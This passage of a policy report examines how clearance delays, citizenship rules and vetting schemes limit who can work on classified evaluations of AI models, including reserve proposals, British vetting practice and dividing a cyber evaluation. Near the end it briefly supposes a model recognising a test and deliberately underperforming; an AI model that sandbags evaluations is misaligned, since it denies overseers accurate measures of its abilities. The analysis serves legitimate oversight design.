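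Scrutiny does not always reduce effort. Sim and Hong (2025), cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that US–China tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder. Employees who feel under suspicion may work harder to protect their jobs, so the extra effort does not show that they are content. Still, the finding is a reason not to apply results from universities directly to the staff of AI companies.

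Clear vetting rules might even help foreign researchers keep their jobs. Just Security proposes light checks for most employees and close scrutiny only for those who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards. A company that could show officials such a system would have a stronger argument against the next proposal to exclude all foreign staff.

### An estimate of the usable team

If a company or agency invites 100 researchers to join a classified project, the number who can take part is 100 multiplied by the share who are eligible, the share of those who are willing, the share of applicants who are approved, and the share of approvals that arrive in time. The table gives a low and a high case, and most of the inputs are assumptions.

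| Share | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 44% | 90% | Earlier estimate of 10 to 56 non-citizens on a team of 100 |
| Willing | 60% | 95% | Assumed, with no direct data |
| Approved | 90% | 98% | High case uses the overall approval rate; low case is assumed |
| Cleared in time | 25% | 90% | Assumed, with a deadline of six months (low) or a year (high) |
| **Usable team** | **6 people** | **75 people** | Product of the four shares |

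The willingness figures are the most speculative. The low figure is close to the 55% of grant holders surveyed by Xie and colleagues who did not want to avoid further federal grants, but that survey covered a group with particular reasons for fear. The timing figures are at least consistent with the average 243-day wait for a first Top Secret clearance, which falls between six months and a year.

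Timing makes the biggest difference. Raising only the timing share from its low to its high value would increase the low-case team from 6 people to 21. Raising only eligibility would increase it to 12, raising only willingness would increase it to 9, and raising only approval would leave it at 6. If the deadline were 30 days away and nobody already had a clearance, the team would probably have almost no members, whatever the other shares were.

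If the project could wait for every approval, the low case would rise to 24 people and the high case to 84. Citizenship would then be the main limit on participation. In the low case, the citizenship rule excludes 56 people, and another 18 are eligible but unwilling. In the high case, the figures are 10 and about 5. On these assumptions, the rules exclude more potential participants than they deter.

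A project that needs five particular specialists is less likely to get them than if the citizenship rule were the only obstacle. If each specialist is as likely to take part as anyone else, the project has about a 24% chance of getting all five in the high case and about a 26% chance of getting at least one in the low case.

The estimate leaves out people who quit the company or the country because of the rules. As a rough guide, the researchers in the Carnegie study left US institutions at about 2% a year. If a clearance rule doubled that rate among the 56 non-citizens in the low case, about one more person would leave each year. That is far fewer than the 56 who could not be cleared, but the company would lose that person's unclassified work as well.

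## Ways to involve researchers who cannot be cleared in time or at all

A classified project with a six-month deadline loses most of its American researchers because clearances take too long, so the most useful remedies for citizens are those that save time. A faster process would not make non-citizens eligible, so they need a different kind of remedy. Outside evaluators can have either problem and would gain most if officials classified less of the work.

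### Interim clearances and one-day briefings

Interim clearances, which officials grant before the final decision, can shorten the wait by several months, according to people whom the Institute for Law & AI interviewed. One said the Defense Department had been moving towards issuing them in days or weeks. That may still be too slow for the government's 30-day review of a new model. A company employee nominated on the review's first day would spend about 20 days on the form and her sponsor's checks. If the interim decision took another two weeks, she would start on day 34. If her company nominated her five weeks before the review, she would be ready when it began.

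An interim clearance depends on a clean first check, so researchers with parents in China or recent drug use are unlikely to get one, even though they probably face the longest full investigations. According to the institute, some agencies also restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. An interim Secret clearance normally excludes SCI and communications security information, so it might not give researchers access to the NSA's benchmark.

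Interim clearances are a security risk because they let people see secrets before investigators have checked them properly. When the government had a backlog of 700,000 cases, Federal Times reported that agencies had inadvertently given interim clearances to criminals, including killers and rapists. Officials can withdraw an interim clearance as soon as they discover a problem, but the holder will still know what she has already read. They could reduce the risk by showing interim holders the results for their own company's model but not the rest of the benchmark.

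One-day briefings are faster still. In 2013 the FBI gave bank executives one-day clearances so they could join a classified video conference about attacks on their websites. Federal officials did something similar for state election officials in 2018. The NSA could use the same method to tell a company's head of safety which attack a model had carried out, so that she knew what the retraining had to fix. But she could not discuss it with her team or spend a week studying the test logs, which is often necessary to find a mistake.

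The 1995 executive order on clearances lets officials give researchers who already have a lower clearance access to specific material at a higher level for up to 180 days, if the need is not expected to recur. A researcher with a Secret clearance could use this to help with one Top Secret evaluation, but not to evaluate every new model.

The 2009 order on classified information lets an agency head disclose such information in an emergency to people who are otherwise ineligible, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The provision has no citizenship condition, so it could cover a Chinese engineer who was the only person able to stop a dangerous model, but it would not cover routine testing.

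### Existing clearances and past drug use

For researchers who already have a clearance from another agency, the government mainly needs to honour it. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances, but the Institute for Law & AI found that people who move between agencies can wait weeks or months, partly because agencies interpret the standards differently. One expert told the institute that contractors have even more trouble than government staff. A clearance that has been inactive for more than 24 months no longer counts, so a former NSA analyst who joined an AI company three years ago would have to apply for a new one.

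Faster recognition of existing clearances would add little security risk, since the government has already investigated the people who hold them. But a second check sometimes finds what the first one missed, and an agency that uses polygraphs may not want to rely on an agency that doesn't. Faster recognition also wouldn't help people who have never had a clearance, which probably includes most AI safety researchers.

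Agencies are similarly inconsistent about past drug use. The institute reports that they often treat use within a year of the application as disqualifying. Some tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use from several years ago. An applicant's chances can therefore depend on which agency sponsors her.

The institute proposes that agencies agree on common guidelines and consider a shorter look-back period for past drug use by AI security experts with critical skills. Agency heads could also grant waivers under written criteria, if the agency documents that the person's expertise is essential to a specific, urgent mission and that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. Neither change would help current drug users, because the Bond Amendment forbids waivers for them.

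Common guidelines are easy to defend, since two agencies should not reach opposite decisions on the same facts. An exception for AI experts is harder to justify. If drug use two years ago barely predicts whether someone can keep a secret, that is just as true for translators and mechanics. If it does predict carelessness, the government should worry about it more in people with access to its most sensitive tests.

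The institute also recommends moving AI experts to the front of the queue in a crisis. They would go through the same checks, so this would add little direct security risk. Adding 300 priority cases would equal about 0.25% of the June 2026 investigation backlog. But their investigations would still take time, and every other group with urgent work could ask for the same treatment.

### A reserve of people cleared in advance

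The most ambitious way to avoid delay is to clear people before they are needed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) proposes a National AI Reserve Corps. A government office would recruit experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and research centres, sponsor their clearances, and call them in when an AI-related crisis began. Until then, they would keep their ordinary jobs.

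Reservists would serve as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Unlike regular officials, they could keep receiving a salary from their usual employer. They would also train together, perhaps twice a year, because former officials warned that civilians from different institutions tend to get confused about who is in charge. The proposal suggests holding the training alongside major AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway.

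A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000, so 200 would cost just over $1 million. Preparing before a crisis would save a lot of time, because outside experts must be hired as well as cleared. According to the proposal, even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious obstacle. Federal criminal law bars special government employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their employer. If an OpenAI model caused an emergency, reservists from OpenAI would know the model best but might have to stay out of the government's response. Reservists from Anthropic might also have a conflict if the outcome would affect a competitor's business. Agencies can sometimes grant waivers or keep reservists away from particular decisions, but arranging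 this for each person takes time.

Hiring experts as contractors can avoid some of these problems. An agency could put them on what the proposal calls a "zero-hour" contract, clearing them in advance and paying only for the hours they work. The conflict-of-interest rules for government employees generally don't apply to contractors, although the agency must still guard against giving their company an unfair advantage. Once a suitable framework contract exists, the agency can usually place an order under it within weeks, or one to two months at most.

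A reserve creates a security risk because it increases the number of cleared people working at companies that foreign intelligence services want to penetrate. The need-to-know rule limits this risk, since reservists would see little classified information until the government called them in. The reserve would still exclude non-citizens, and the proposal leaves the question of how to involve them to future research.

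### The government's own reserve

President Trump ordered something similar in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026. Section 5(b) gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could meet the 3 October deadline just by starting work. Trump did not specify the reserve's size, its pay or how its members would get clearances.

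Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea untested and expected problems with clearance times, intellectual property and private-sector pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the memorandum gave the reserve no money of its own and that a later president could drop it. The group wants Congress to create a reserve of cleared experts through the annual defence bill, which would give the reserve a budget and a firmer legal basis.

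The first public sign of progress was a draft recruitment site at scout.gov. OPM briefly published it on 1 December 2026, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which summarises a report by The Washington Sun. The site sought technology workers who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department (now the Department of War) in emergencies, including on where advanced models fail. OPM said that staff had published the draft in error but that it reflected Trump's order.

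| | Proposed Reserve Corps | Government's Strategic Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and research centres | Private-sector technology workers, according to the draft site |
| Clearances | The government sponsors them before a crisis | Members must have them; who would sponsor new ones is unclear |
| Status | Special government employees | Probably special government employees |
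| Legal basis | Preferably an act of Congress with its own funding | Presidential memorandum |
| Position in December 2026 | Proposal | Draft recruitment site, taken offline |

Wolfram reports that applicants must be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already have a clearance when they apply, the reserve will mostly recruit former officials and defence contractors, and will do little for a researcher at METR or Anthropic who has never had one. If OPM will instead sponsor people after choosing them, the reserve could remove much of the delay. OPM should decide which rule applies before it relaunches the site.

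The draft also said that volunteers would not advise on matters tied to their employers, and that OPM was still working on conflict-of-interest rules with ethics officials. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told The Washington Sun that similar arrangements had been tried and proved difficult. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists said the government needed more than a "band aid" of temporary advisers. Her criticism is fair, because part-time experts depend on permanent staff who know what to ask them. The administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of government.

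Two existing programmes bring in technical people in other ways. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that OPM's Tech Force, which recruits engineers for two years, had taken on about 500 by November. In March, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) had proposed adding a part-time reserve to it. The Army Reserve also has a unit for technology executives, Detachment 201, whose members include the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that ethics watchdogs want answers about the unit. Detachment 201 is not designed to supply the specialists who test models, though its executives may give the Army good advice on technology.

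### Vetting by access instead of nationality

Of these schemes, only the emergency rule helps non-citizens. The best-developed proposal for non-citizens is from the export-control specialists Khawam and Schnabel, who argued in Just Security in July 2026 that AI companies should vet employees according to the harm their access could cause.

They would build this into a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who in a company may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-assessment.

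The proposal has three levels of scrutiny:

| Employee's access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no special access | A check of immigration status and government watch lists |
| Querying unreleased models, or running cyber or weapons evaluations | A review of travel, contacts, and business or financial ties involving countries of concern |
| Ability to move model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and standards adapted from the clearance guidelines |

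The middle level borrows from the rules on military technology, which in some cases let organisations screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of excluding them by nationality. Regular travel to such a country would count, and so would continuing contact with its officials or citizens. A researcher who often visits her parents in China would probably need further screening, so the burden would still fall mainly on people from a few countries, but they could at least explain their ties.

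Suppose a safety team of 100 has 40 non-citizens, spread evenly across roles. If half the team does ordinary work, 40% use unreleased models and 10% can move weights, then 20 of the non-citizens would need only the light check, 16 the contacts review and four the fullest vetting. An order like the one in June 2026 would cut off all 40, except any with green cards or protected status. Vetting by level would let the company concentrate its investigators on the few people who could do the most damage, and it could apply the same levels to its American staff.

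Khawam and Schnabel also want companies to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' replies. In most industries, companies need only record who opened a file, because the controlled information is already in it. An AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has written down, so only a record of the conversation shows whether it did. The logs would deter misuse and help a company report its own violations. They would also give managers a detailed record of researchers' work, which could discourage legitimate experiments on dangerous behaviour unless the company restricted who could read the logs.

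Export-control limits on Chinese nationals would still apply after vetting. Khawam and Schnabel would keep even vetted Chinese nationals off work designed to get weapons-related answers from a model, but would let them use the model for other work.

The proposal is a good response to broad export orders, but it would not help with classified work. A non-citizen who passed the strictest level of company vetting would still be ineligible for a clearance and could at most get a Limited Access Authorization, which is rarely granted. How much the proposal would weaken security depends on how well a company can judge foreign ties without access to intelligence files.

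### California law and federal help with vetting

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where state law complicates this kind of vetting. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and get written permission. The employee can also ask for a copy of the report.

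Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. If a report said that an employee's cousin was suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, giving the employee a copy could warn the cousin. But the right to see the report protects people from errors, such as an investigator confusing two people with the same common Chinese name.

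Trump's memorandum could help with this. Section 4(c), on partnerships between security agencies and AI companies, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help the agencies may offer, along with threat intelligence and joint exercises in attacking AI models. The partnerships were due within 120 days, but the agencies don't seem to have explained publicly how the vetting would work.

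Khawam and Schnabel suggest in Just Security that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about the employee's access. They also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a few sensitive jobs and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

A secret recommendation would make vetting more accurate, but could be unfair to the employee. A citizen who is refused a clearance normally gets a statement of reasons and can appeal. A foreign engineer might learn only that her company had moved her to another team, without knowing the government was involved. The agencies could reduce this risk by letting an official outside the original investigation review disputed cases, and by telling the employee as much of the reason as they safely can.

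### How Britain vets foreign researchers

Britain's vetting rules give more weight to how long someone has lived in the country than to citizenship. The government starts with the baseline personnel security standard, a pre-employment check of identity, the right to work, recent employment and criminal record. It has three main levels of national security vetting above that.

| Level | What it is for | Usual minimum UK residence |
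|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Ordinary government work | None |
| Counter-terrorist check | Work near public figures, sensitive sites or material useful to terrorists | 3 years |
| Security check | Regular access to Secret material | 5 years |
| Developed vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | 10 years |

These periods give investigators enough British records to check, and departments can sometimes accept shorter ones. None of the levels is open only to British citizens. A Chinese citizen who has lived in London for six years can in principle apply for a security check, while an American who arrived last month would normally not have lived there long enough. In the United States, a foreign citizen could not get a clearance even after 20 years of residence.

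The British government reserves some posts for UK nationals, the intelligence agencies generally require British citizenship, and officials can restrict particular documents to British readers. A foreigner who passes a security check may therefore have much less access than a British colleague at the same level.

The AI Security Institute uses this flexibility by requiring only the baseline check for its red team, though it prefers the counter-terrorist check. The baseline check usually takes days or a few weeks, so a foreign researcher could start work soon after moving to London. She might have to wait three years to meet the usual residence requirement for the counter-terrorist check.

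The official vetting service has aimed to finish most counter-terrorist and security checks within 25 days and most developed vetting within 95. The National Audit Office reported in January 2023 that the service had been missing its targets, so applicants could not rely on these times. Even so, the 25-day target for Secret access is about an eighth of the 197 days that American company staff waited on average in mid-2026. The comparison is rough because the two countries make different checks and may start counting at different points.

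The British approach carries a security risk, because a few years of clean local records don't show whether another government has a hold over someone. Citizenship doesn't show this either. Klaus Fuchs kept spying for the Soviet Union after he became British. The United States may have more to learn from Britain's practice of letting foreigners test unreleased models without giving all of them access to secrets. Trump could allow the same at CAISI, where much of the work is already unclassified. Making long-term residents eligible for clearances would require changes to the 1995 order, and American allies might object to having their intelligence shown to non-citizens.

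### Publishing more about classified tests

Outside evaluators who cannot get a clearance depend on what the government publishes. De Mooy argues that officials should keep technical findings secret but disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. She also wants annual figures on models reviewed, waiting times and outcomes, and prompt public notice when a review leads to a restriction. These disclosures would reveal little to an attacker and would show whether the government usually finished reviews within 30 days.

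De Mooy would also publish a simple threshold so that developers know when to expect a review. Export rules for chips already use public performance figures this way. The obvious equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which a company knows in advance. But as she acknowledges, developers can use better algorithms or further training to produce a more dangerous model without crossing the threshold. Companies could therefore use a computing threshold to decide when to contact the government, but it could not replace a test of what the model can do.

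Trump's memorandum leaves some room for publication. It required the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, at suitable classification levels, for review "prior to publication, where appropriate". Officials could publish the general method and keep the individual tasks classified, though they can also decide that publication is not appropriate. These methods may also differ from those of the benchmark for new commercial models.

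### Dividing one cyber evaluation

Officials could also divide an evaluation so that only the sensitive part needs cleared staff. Suppose the government wants to know whether a new model can break into a water company's control network. The invented figures below illustrate how officials might divide the work.

| Part of the evaluation | Person-weeks | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the question and scoring rules | 4 | Uncleared researchers |
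| Building a practice network from public software | 10 | Uncleared researchers |
| Finding the tools and instructions that get the best performance from the model | 8 | Company staff and outside evaluators |
| Running 40 tasks based on publicly known flaws | 8 | Company staff and outside evaluators |
| Running 10 tasks based on secret flaws or foreign methods | 8 | Cleared staff |
| Comparing the results and writing a public summary | 2 | Cleared staff |

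The evaluation takes 40 person-weeks, of which 30 are unclassified. To finish in four weeks, the government would need ten cleared people if it classified everything, but only three if it separated the unclassified work. Seven or eight researchers without clearances, who could include non-citizens, would do the unclassified work.

The open part would also make the classified part more reliable. Both groups would connect the model to the practice network with the same software, so outside researchers could find faults in that software before the secret tasks began. If the model did well on the open tasks but failed all the secret ones, the cleared staff would know to look for a technical fault as well as a lack of ability.

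The division creates some security problems. Unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined, and the 2009 order allows officials to classify such a compilation. For example, the choice of practice network might suggest which utilities the government is worried about. A model might also discover a serious new flaw during an open task, so the team would need a rule for stopping work and telling the software's maker. Some foreign researchers could still face export controls in the open part, because the model's answers might contain controlled information.

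### Why a summary cannot replace the test

Suppose the public summary of this evaluation says that the model completed three of the ten secret tasks, and that the threshold was five. Readers might wrongly conclude that the model was safely below the threshold. A model with an even chance of completing each task would complete three or fewer about 17% of the time. If the summary said only "below the threshold", readers would not know that the test had only ten tasks.

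The low score could also have other explanations. A server might have crashed during four of the tasks, or the staff might have given the model too little time. The model might have refused to attack the network because its safeguards were still on, or it might have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. An expert could often tell from the logs which explanation was right, but the summary would look the same in each case.

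A better summary would give the number of attempts, the time allowed and the state of the safeguards, which would reveal little about the tasks themselves. It would still omit any problem that nobody had noticed, such as a crashed server, and outside reviewers are most useful for finding such problems.

The government could get some of that scrutiny without opening the whole test. It could give the logs to an independent cleared group such as JASON, or let uncleared researchers design tasks for cleared staff to run alongside the secret ones. It could also publish old tasks once users had installed patches for the software flaws involved. Outsiders could then rerun those tasks and check whether the NSA had scored them correctly, though probably too late to affect the decision on the original model. Tasks based on foreign spies' methods might have to stay secret for much longer, because publishing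 them could reveal how the United States had learned of those methods.
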